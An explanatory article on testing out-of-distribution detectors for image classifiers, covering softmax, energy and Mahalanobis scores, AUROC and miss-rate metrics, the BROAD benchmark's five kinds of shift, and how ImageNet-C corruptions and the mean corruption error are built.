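# Testing out-of-distribution detectors in vision models with image corruptions and combined attacks

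## What does a detector do, and how is it usually tested?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples. The list normally has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier gives every picture one of the known labels. An out-of-distribution detector (a detector, for short) is the part of a vision system that decides whether an image is familiar, meaning that it comes from the training distribution, or unfamiliar, and rejects the unfamiliar ones. Detectors matter most where a wrong label does harm. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a self-driving system, which should issue a warning and hand control to the driver when it meets a scene or object that was not in its training data.

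Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, draw the arrangement for a system that reads traffic signs. A detector sits beside the classifier, and the classifier's label counts only if the detector accepts the image. Now the camera picks up a mailbox. No label on the classifier's list is correct for a mailbox, so a good detector rejects the picture. If the detector lets it through, the classifier returns a sign as it always does, in the drawing "speed limit 70". (In the drawing somebody has doctored the mailbox picture to get it past the detector, but a weak detector will pass undoctored pictures too.)

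The car's response to a rejection has to be engineered separately. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the response to a new kind of object cannot rely on getting a better label from the system. A backup camera may help the system recognize a stop sign in a noisy picture, but it won't help with the mailbox, which is a new kind of object.

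To make its decision, the detector reduces each image *x* to a single number, the unfamiliarity score *S(x)*, and compares that number with a threshold τ:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) < \tau$$

Designers usually set the threshold τ using only familiar images, because they seldom know in advance what unfamiliar images the system will meet. They often choose the value that 95% of familiar images score below. Lowering τ catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones. Many authors instead compute a familiarity score and reject images that score below the threshold, which is the same detector with the score's sign flipped.

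### Where the score comes from

The oldest and simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit; write *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the logit of class *i*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using one minus the largest of these probabilities as the unfamiliarity score. They acknowledged that the largest probability is a poor measure of confidence. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, and their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The method still works to some extent because a detector only needs to rank images, and unfamiliar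 images tend to get somewhat lower confidence than familiar ones, even when both values are high.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the same logits and combine them differently:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here *T* is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1, and higher energy means a less familiar image. The gain over softmax is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Take one image with logits 10, 0 and 0, and another with logits 5, −5 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get a confidence of 99.99%. Their energies are about −10 and −5. Energy keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax throws away, and training tends to push energy down on the images the network learns from. Liu and colleagues show a real pair with the same pattern: a familiar photograph and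 an unfamiliar house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. (The sign trips people up. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) prints the same formula and then has unfamiliar inputs getting the lower energy, the reverse of the original result.)

A third family of detectors uses features instead of logits. Features are the long list of numbers that represents each image one layer earlier in the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector of each class over the training images and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the new image to the nearest class average, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. An image far from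 every class average is suspect, even if the classifier is confident. The full version also changes the input slightly before scoring and takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers.

All three scores work on a network that is already trained. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduces a method that retrains the network on its normal training images together with a large, varied set of other images, called auxiliary outliers. The network is trained to give the correct label on normal images, while on outliers the training objective penalises any departure from equal probability for every class. The retrained network's softmax confidence then serves as the score. For small photographs, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after pictures that also appeared in the training data were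 removed.

The method depends on the detector generalising from the outliers it was trained on to other kinds, and to a fair extent it did. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could then detect emojis as well. When the training outliers were made by distorting images with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

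Newer detectors mostly refine these ideas. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors that need no retraining. Some use the logits, some measure distances between features, some clip or prune the network's activations before computing an energy score, and a couple combine features with logits.

### New classes, changed appearances and the standard test

An image can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the image shows a class that was absent from training, such as a bicycle for a system that never learned bicycles. Under covariate shift, the class is known but looks different, for example because of blur, snow or another camera. A move to night-time driving is a covariate shift, since the categories may all be familiar and performance may still drop. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024)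 treats the two shifts as independent axes. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where *X* stands for images and *Y* for labels, semantic shift changes both the distribution of labels *P(Y)* and the distribution of images *P(X)*. Covariate shift changes *P(X)* but does not change the set of labels.

Not all papers use the same terms. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects with odd attributes or in odd situations, such as an overturned truck.

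Researchers usually test detectors on semantic shift, using natural novelty, meaning clean, unmodified images of classes absent from training. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the main focus of existing research. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and hold back some of its images as the familiar test set. A second dataset that shares no classes with the first provides the unfamiliar test set. The detector scores every image in both test sets, and researchers measure how well the scores separate the two.

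Two pairs of datasets are common in these tests. The small one pairs CIFAR-10, tiny colour photographs of ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, with SVHN, cropped pictures of house-number digits. The large one pairs ImageNet, 1,000 classes of photographs, with plant pictures from iNaturalist. The second pairing comes from *MOS* (2021), for which researchers chose concepts that do not overlap with ImageNet's.

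Testers have to remove images of the training classes from the unfamiliar set. Otherwise, a detector trained on CIFAR-10, which includes trucks, would be marked wrong for correctly accepting a truck. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used testing framework, removed 1,203 images from one of its unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10 and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with CIFAR-10's classes. It also separates "near" novelty, which resembles the training data or proves hard to detect in practice, from "far" novelty, which is easier. SVHN and iNaturalist both count as far.

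### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a tester has 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images and sets the threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar images | 950 | 50 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar images | 30 | 970 |

The 50 rejected familiar images are false alarms and the 30 accepted unfamiliar images are misses, so the detector has a 3% miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Fixing the false alarm rate first makes miss rates comparable between detectors, since any detector can avoid all misses by rejecting every image.

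The other common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not require choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images rejected as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

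The exact AUROC depends on the individual scores, which the table doesn't give, but the table shows that it is between 92.15% and 99.85%. There are a million ways to pair an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. Each of the 970 caught images scores higher than each of the 950 accepted familiar images, so at least 921,500 pairs are in the right order. Each of the 30 misses scores lower than each of the 50 false alarms, so at least 1,500 pairs are in the wrong order.

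The miss rate at one fixed threshold and the AUROC, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, can rank two detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the miss rate from 48.49% to 35.59% but also lowered the AUROC slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar images are. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, the detector in the table raises about 50 false alarms for every unfamiliar image it correctly flags. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

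The word "positive" has two meanings in the original papers. Lee, Liu, Chen and Rozumnyi, each with their colleagues, treat familiar images as the positive class. A "false positive" is then an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts, and their "FPR at 95% TPR" (or "at 5% FNR") is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. Their "FPR95" is the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the table above, the false positive rate is 3% by the first convention and 5% by the second. AUROC is the same under both.

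### How detectors score on the standard test

Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 against six unfamiliar datasets. At a 5% false-alarm rate, softmax confidence missed an average of 50.54% of unfamiliar images, Mahalanobis distance 26.95% and Outlier Exposure 3.66%. Training on outliers seems to help greatly here, but it requires a suitable set of them. Zhang and colleagues left such methods out of their full ImageNet test, partly because it is hard to find outliers at that scale that do not overlap with the test images.

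Detector rankings also depend on the details of the test. With CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.14% for their full Mahalanobis method and 89.88% for softmax confidence. Zhang and colleagues, using a different network and averaging over four far datasets, got 73.90% for a Mahalanobis method that combines layers, 89.72% for the single-layer version and 90.73% for softmax. Tuning may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The standard Mahalanobis method fits its layer weights on examples of unfamiliar images, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues note, and Zhang and colleagues tuned on unfamiliar images that shared no classes with those in the test. They found that no method was best on all of their benchmarks.

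*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the ordinary recipe, then fell slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further.

The choice of unfamiliar images matters more than any of this. Rozumnyi and colleagues took one strong ImageNet network and reported the best of their 21 detectors for each unfamiliar dataset. The miss rate was 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO (a hand-checked set of new classes), and 65.0% on their own set.

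That set consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation data that were mislabelled and show something outside the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The paper suggests that unfamiliar images from an outside source can bring a covariate shift, which a detector can exploit without recognising that the object is new. The 655 pictures were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so they offer much less of that help. They are also harder because more than half show a close sibling of the labelled class, such as a different breed, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, the 1.2% on iNaturalist was measured on plant images from another collection, and it is a poor guide to how the same detectors will do on a different sort of unfamiliar image.

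## Why is a good score on new kinds of object not enough?

The unfamiliar images in the standard test are clean pictures of things the classifier never learned, but cameras in use also produce other kinds of unexpected images. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, sort the threats to a deployed classifier into five groups, and new classes are only one of them. Small sensor failures and interference from the surroundings add noise to the picture. Severe failures produce black frames or displaced pixels, so the picture no longer shows anything. Changes in contrast or brightness make known objects look different. An attacker may also alter a picture slightly to make the classifier fail.

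Guille-Escuret and colleagues add two more cases. The first is realistic pictures made by generative models, which a system may have to tell from real photographs even when it labels them correctly. The second is pictures that show two known objects at once. If a scanner for dangerous items has to give a single label to a picture of a knife next to a hat, it may label it "hat" and pass it as safe.

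When a known object appears in a poor-quality image, many researchers would rather improve the classifier than reject the image. Guille-Escuret and colleagues reply that flagging such an image can be easier than classifying it correctly, and that many detectors do not change the classifier's accuracy.

### A cue can work for one shift and mislead for another

Every unfamiliarity score relies on some cue that differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. Designers usually pick a cue because it works on new classes. Other shifts may leave that cue unchanged or make the images look more familiar to the detector.

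Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of CSI, a detector that Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, built on contrastive learning. This kind of training pulls together the features of two altered versions of one picture and pushes apart the features of different pictures. The basic CSI score multiplies two quantities:

$$s(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

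Here *z(x)* is the feature vector of the new image and the *x<sub>m</sub>* are the training images. The first factor is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image, which depends only on the direction of the vectors. The second is the norm, or length, of the new image's vector. A high score means the image is familiar. Tack and colleagues included the norm because their training tends to lengthen the vectors of familiar images, so a short vector suggests a new class.

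An example with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. A familiar image with similarity 0.9 and norm 20 scores 0.9 × 20 = 18. An image of a new class with similarity 0.7 and norm 12 scores 8.4, so the detector rejects it. But if an attacker alters a picture in a way that leaves its similarity at 0.7 and raises its norm to 30, it scores 21, higher than the familiar image. Guille-Escuret and colleagues raise this only as a possibility and did not test CSI itself.

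Even among new classes, a detector that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and other detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and found that none was inherently better than the rest.

Optimising a detector for new classes can also harm the classifier it protects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment with Outlier Exposure, which retrains a network on auxiliary outliers. The retrained network was better at detecting new classes on most datasets, but worse at classifying known objects under covariate shift, including 15 types of corruption.

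### Five kinds of shift in one benchmark

To see how far the problem goes, Guille-Escuret and colleagues built BROAD, a benchmark with ImageNet as the familiar set and twelve unfamiliar datasets covering five kinds of shift:

- **New classes:** three existing collections, including the iNaturalist plants.
- **Corruptions:** blur, Gaussian noise, snow and raised brightness, which a program applies to ImageNet pictures at the highest of five severities.
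- **Adversarial noise:** small pixel changes computed to cause an error, limited to ε = 0.05 per pixel. One set comes from PGD, which adjusts the pixels in 40 steps, and one from AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks.
- **Generated images:** 25 pictures per ImageNet class from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and 25 per class from a Stable Diffusion model prompted with the class name.
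- **Several labels:** 2,000 photographs in which at least two known classes take up much of the picture.

The photographs with several labels come from another collection, COCO, so a detector might react to the source rather than the second object. To check, the researchers made a matching set of COCO photographs, each with only one known class. Detectors performed close to chance on this set, which suggests that the second object explains the results.

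They tested 17 scores on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), without tuning on unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, of five single detectors and one combined detector on the ViT.

| Detector | New classes | Corruptions | Adversarial | Generated | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM (features and logits) | 95.8 | 79.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
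| Energy | 95.5 | 83.8 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| DICE (drops some weights) | 55.7 | 86.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 95.0 | 92.8 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

ViM does very well on new classes but is close to guessing on adversarial images. DICE does poorly on new classes, so a tester who looked only at those would reject it, yet it was the best single detector on generated images and the second best on both corruptions and adversarial images. All-layer Mahalanobis beats every other single detector on corruptions and adversarial noise, but it falls to 26.1% on pictures with several labels. That is much worse than guessing, as the detector usually rates a picture of two objects as more typical than an ordinary ImageNet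 picture.

A detector's ranking also depends on the network. Of the 17 detectors, last-layer Mahalanobis had the best average on the ViT and the third worst on the ResNet-50.

Corruptions are not always harder to detect than new classes. On the ResNet-50, all 17 scores did better on corruptions. One reason is that the corruptions were severe. Gaussian noise reduced the network's accuracy from 74.2% on clean images to 5.7%. Another is that ImageNet-O, one of the new-class collections, was very hard for this network. Energy reached an AUROC of 90.6% on iNaturalist but only 41.8% on ImageNet-O. Milder corruptions were harder to detect. On the ViT, energy scored 94.5% on blur but 66.1% on brightness changes, under which the classifier was still right about three times out of four.

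### When the cue reverses

Some detectors did much worse on one set of adversarial images than their averages show. Each attack comes in two versions, one computed for the ResNet-50 and one for the ViT, and the researchers tested both versions on both networks. On the ViT, energy scored between 63% and 77% on three of the four resulting sets. On the fourth, PGD computed for the ViT itself, energy scored 25.2%, softmax confidence 26.6% and ViM 26.7%.

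An AUROC of 25% means that the detector scores an attacked image as more familiar than a clean one in about three comparisons out of four. This makes sense for scores that depend on confidence, since PGD repeatedly alters the image to favour a wrong answer and can leave the classifier very confident in it. The ranking by logit norm, which is related to CSI's cue, reversed even more sharply on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 56.0% on iNaturalist and 13.5% on PGD images computed for that network. Last-layer Mahalanobis, which uses distances between features, did much better, with an AUROC of 78.5% on the ViT set on which energy failed.

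Ordinary corruptions can also reverse a cue. Mahalanobis distance computed only on the ViT's first block of layers had an AUROC of 7.0% on snow, meaning it nearly always rated snowy pictures as more familiar than clean ones. The same measure on the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 88.7%.

The researchers aimed all of these attacks at the classifiers and did not design any of the adversarial images to lower a detector's unfamiliarity score. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that attacks which also target the detector typically go undetected, so even the 85.6% for all-layer Mahalanobis applies only when the attacker does not know about the detector or does not try to fool it.

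### Combining scores that fail in different places

Since the detectors have different weaknesses, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. Their ensemble for the ViT computes eight scores for each image and treats them as one vector *s*. It then models how these vectors are distributed for familiar images, using a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

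Each component has a weight π<sub>i</sub>, a centre μ<sub>i</sub> and a covariance matrix Σ<sub>i</sub>, which records how the scores vary together. The researchers used ten components and fitted them to correctly classified images from a held-out ImageNet set of 45,000. An image is suspect if *p(s)* is low.

Unlike an average of the scores, the mixture can detect unusual combinations of them. Suppose two scores normally rise and fall together. If an image has one slightly high score and one slightly low, each may look ordinary alone, but the combination is rare, so the mixture gives it a low probability. The mixture also doesn't assume which direction is bad, so an abnormally confident image can stand out as much as an abnormally unsure one. On the PGD images that reversed the energy score's ranking and lowered its result to 25.2%, the ensemble scored 73.7%.

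It averaged 84.4% over the five shifts on the ViT, compared with 77.6% for the best single detector. It was rarely the best on any one kind of shift, and on new classes it was slightly worse than last-layer Mahalanobis. Its advantage was that it did not score very badly on any of the shifts. The gain was much smaller on the ResNet-50, where the version made for that network averaged 73.9% and SHE, the best single detector, averaged 71.9%.

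The full ViT ensemble takes 11.5 times as long as running the classifier alone. A version with five fast-to-compute scores takes 1.25 times as long and averages 82.7%, so it is more practical for a camera that has to respond quickly.

### An earlier test with traffic signs

Two years before BROAD, Ferreira and colleagues tested three detectors on 79 sets of images. They borrowed the approach from dependability engineering, where testers deliberately introduce faults into a system to see how it responds. The familiar images were German traffic signs or came from CIFAR-10. The faults included new classes, adversarial noise, and 19 image transformations at low and high intensity.

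Each detector monitors a different part of the classifier. ALOOC uses the input. It tries to reconstruct the picture as a known class and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor. Outside-the-box uses a hidden layer and rejects pictures whose activations fall outside boxes drawn around the training activations. ODIN uses the output, in the form of an adjusted softmax confidence.

The study measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the detector's decisions with the truth:

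$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of unfamiliar images rejected, *TN* the number of familiar images accepted, *FP* the number of familiar images rejected, and *FN* the number of unfamiliar images accepted. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. A detector that catches 970 of 1,000 unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 familiar ones scores 0.92.

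| Detector | New classes, three tests | Signs, heavy snow | Signs, heavy fog | CIFAR-10, heavy snow | CIFAR-10, heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Outside-the-box | 0.11 to 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ODIN | 0.03 to 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

On traffic signs, ALOOC detected heavy snow well but did worse than guessing in heavy fog. On CIFAR-10, it was useless in snow and fairly good in fog. Testing it on only one kind of weather, or only one dataset, would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

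However, these detectors were also weak on new classes, where no score exceeded 0.23. The study therefore shows inconsistency but, unlike BROAD, cannot show a fall from a good score on the standard test.

There are also reasons to think better-built versions would have done better. The classifier was a LeNet, an old and simple design with around 100,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. Ferreira and colleagues list the lack of larger networks as a limitation. The thresholds are a bigger worry, because MCC depends on a single threshold. For ALOOC, the researchers used the average reconstruction error of each class. A detector that rejects every image with above-average error will reject many familiar images, and in the new-class tests ALOOC's false alarm rate was between 50% and 63%. A threshold that 95% of familiar images pass might have given quite different results.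 But the original ALOOC paper did not specify a threshold, and the researchers refused to tune anything on unfamiliar images because a real system would not have them.

False alarms also cause harm that a detection score doesn't measure. On familiar traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. When a detector could cancel its labels, the MCC dropped to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the detectors kept cancelling correct ones.

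### Has the inconsistency narrowed?

More researchers now test detectors on several kinds of shift, and some recent detectors have fewer severe weaknesses, but none does well on every kind.

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) study feature shaping, which passes each feature value through a simple function before computing an energy score. Some existing detectors clip large values, and others set small ones to zero. The researchers look for the function that best separates familiar from unfamiliar features while discarding irrelevant information. Which function is best depends on the assumed distribution of the unfamiliar features. Assuming a distribution with more extreme values, for example, favours setting small feature values to zero. The choice of a shaping rule can therefore include an implicit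 assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Their own detector, PLF, uses a function made of three straight pieces, which can approximate the best shape under several assumptions. They tuned it on new classes and then tested it, without retuning, on eight other datasets that covered corruptions, artistic styles, adversarial noise, generated images and images with several labels. On a ResNet-50, it came first of 21 detectors on new classes, with an average AUROC of 89.0%, and second on the other shifts, with 71.2%. Softmax confidence with an adjusted temperature came first on the other shifts, with 71.7%, but twelfth on new classes.

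PLF improves on plain energy by 5.0 points on new classes and 2.2 on the other shifts, so the gap between the two tests grew from 15.0 points to 17.8. One of the eight datasets, ImageNet-V2, is a new collection of ordinary photographs of the known classes. A detector that cannot tell it from ImageNet is arguably working correctly, so the average for the other shifts looks slightly worse than it should. Other detectors also have large weak spots. ViM, for example, scored 84.9% on corruptions but 38.3% on BigGAN images.

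Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to flag only those changes that matter to the classifier. Their score for an image *x* is

$$r(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log p(x) \; + \; \Delta f(x)$$

Here *f* is an output of the classifier and *p* is the distribution of training images. A diffusion model estimates the vector ∇log *p(x)*, which points in the direction that would make the image more typical of the training data. The gradient ∇*f(x)* points in the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest. Their product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The remaining term, Δ*f(x)*, measures the curvature of the output and makes the whole expression average to zero on familiar data. On handwritten digits, rotating the digit lowered the accuracy and raised the score, while moving it sideways had little effect on either.

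For ImageNet, Kozyra and Reinert dropped the curvature term, which was too computationally demanding, and combined the responses of many classes. This version had an AUROC of 84.9% on standard unfamiliar datasets and 77.4% on adversarial images, compared with 94.3% and 37.6% for ViM. The new detector performs much more evenly across the two tests, but it scores more than nine points below ViM on the standard one. It also had the best overall average, 79.9% against 76.1% for Mahalanobis distance. That average gives adversarial images twice the weight of the standard datasets, and with equal weights the lead would shrink from 3.8 points to about 0.9.

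They tested corruptions on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. All ten detectors scored between 54% and 63%, and plain energy scored highest. These scores are averages over every corruption type, whereas BROAD used four corruptions at full strength.

However, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors kept a high AUROC on CIFAR-10 for several kinds of unfamiliar image, including flipped pictures and pictures with adversarial noise. Those two kinds scored closer to familiar images than handwritten digits or butterflies did. The scores also overlapped so much that it was hard to tell from them which kind of shift had occurred, which would make it hard for a car to choose between switching cameras and stopping.

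*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for part of the inconsistency. In the last layer of a ViT, corrupted images largely overlap with clean ones, but in earlier layers they separate and form clusters by type of corruption. For NINCO, a set of new classes, the last layer was the most informative. This fits BROAD's results for the ViT, where Mahalanobis distance did better on new classes with the last layer alone and better on corruptions with all layers. Much of the evidence of blur or noise may therefore be lost before it reaches a detector that uses only the end of the network.

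Their detector, SAID, therefore uses activations from several layers. At each layer, a small additional network turns the activations into a code with only a few active entries, and SAID compares this code with the average code of the predicted class. SAID had the best average AUROC on both new classes and covariate shifts, for a ViT and for a ResNet-50. On new classes with the ResNet-50, however, it scored 89.6% to ViM's 89.3%, and ViM had the lower average miss rate. Karmacharya and colleagues did not test adversarial noise, generated images or pictures with several labels, so their results cover only two of BROAD's five kinds of shift.

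What counts as unfamiliar has also changed since BROAD appeared. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that huge collections of web images already contain blur, compression damage and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, the benchmark from which BROAD took its four corruptions. A blurred picture of a dog may therefore be within the training distribution of a model trained on such a collection. *LAION-C* introduces six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models.

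## How are corruption benchmarks built?

The blur, noise, snow and brightness changes in BROAD come from ImageNet-C, a classifier benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier still gives the right label when the image is distorted, and it doesn't include a detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the distortions in advance, partly so that researchers couldn't pick the ones on which their own method did well.

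There are 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, the scattered wrong pixels that bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur from a camera rushing towards the object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
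- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 to the ImageNet validation images, a set of 50,000 pictures kept apart from the training data. The training images stay clean, and the rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because a network that has practised on snow will look more robust than it is. For researchers who need something to tune on, there are four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. (This is why some later papers count 19.)

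### Gaussian noise and fog, step by step

YAMLE, a software library, includes an adapted copy of the original code. Its recipe for Gaussian noise is short:

1. Divide every pixel value by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pixel and colour channel, draw a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it.
3. Raise anything below 0 to 0, lower anything above 1 to 1, and multiply by 255 again.

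For ImageNet-sized images, the standard deviation σ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, depending on the severity. The highest setting equals 97 on the 0–255 brightness scale, so nearly one in five values that start at mid-grey end up at the bottom or top of the scale.

Fog takes more work. The program first makes a fog map *F*, a random pattern with values between 0 and 1. It starts from a coarse grid of points and repeatedly fills in the points between them, giving each new point the average of its four neighbours plus a random amount. The random amount shrinks as the grid gets finer, which produces large soft banks of fog with some finer texture. The program then adds the map to the image *x* and rescales:

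$$x' = (x + aF)\cdot\frac{m}{m + a}$$

Here *m* is the brightest value in the original image and *a* is the amount of fog, which rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. If *m* is 1 and fog of thickness 0.5 covers a dark pixel of 0.2 and a light pixel of 0.8, then at severity 5 they become (0.2 + 1.5)/4 = 0.425 and (0.8 + 1.5)/4 = 0.575. Their difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15, so the object keeps a quarter of its contrast.

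This formula does not depend on an object's distance, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the scene's geometry to create corruptions that are more likely to occur in the real world. They also add some that a 2D method cannot produce, such as one object naturally blocking the view of another. A detector's score on any of these distortions may not predict its behaviour in the field.

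The fog and noise are random, so two people who run the code get slightly different images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers to download the stored files instead of corrupting images on the fly. Rewritten code can add further differences. For example, YAMLE has its own version of motion blur to avoid depending on another library. The stored files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every "noisy" image also has some compression damage.

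### The mean corruption error

For one classifier and one corruption type *c*, let *E<sub>s,c</sub>* be the share of wrong labels at severity *s*. The corruption error adds up the five error rates and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%.

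Some made-up error rates, in percent, show what the division does:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new classifier | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 225 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 60 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 375 |
| Brightness, new classifier | 24 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 38 | 150 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 44 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 58 | 250 |

The corruption error is 225/375 = 60% for fog and 150/250 = 60% for brightness. Fog would weigh more in a plain average of error rates, just because it hides more of the object. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the two corruptions on the same scale and shows that the new classifier improved on AlexNet by the same proportion for both. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work.

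A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, with corruption errors ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but also on clean ones (23.9% against 43.5%). To isolate the error that corruption adds, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error from its error at every severity before dividing by AlexNet's result. On this relative measure the ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, so corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Later training methods reduced the mCE, and by 2022 the best ResNet-50 on their public list scored 53.6% with almost the same clean error as the ordinary one.

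### CIFAR-10-C

Experiments on ImageNet-C are slow, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also released a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019). They made it by corrupting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the same way. Each corruption has its own file, which contains all 10,000 images at each severity, in order from 1 to 5.

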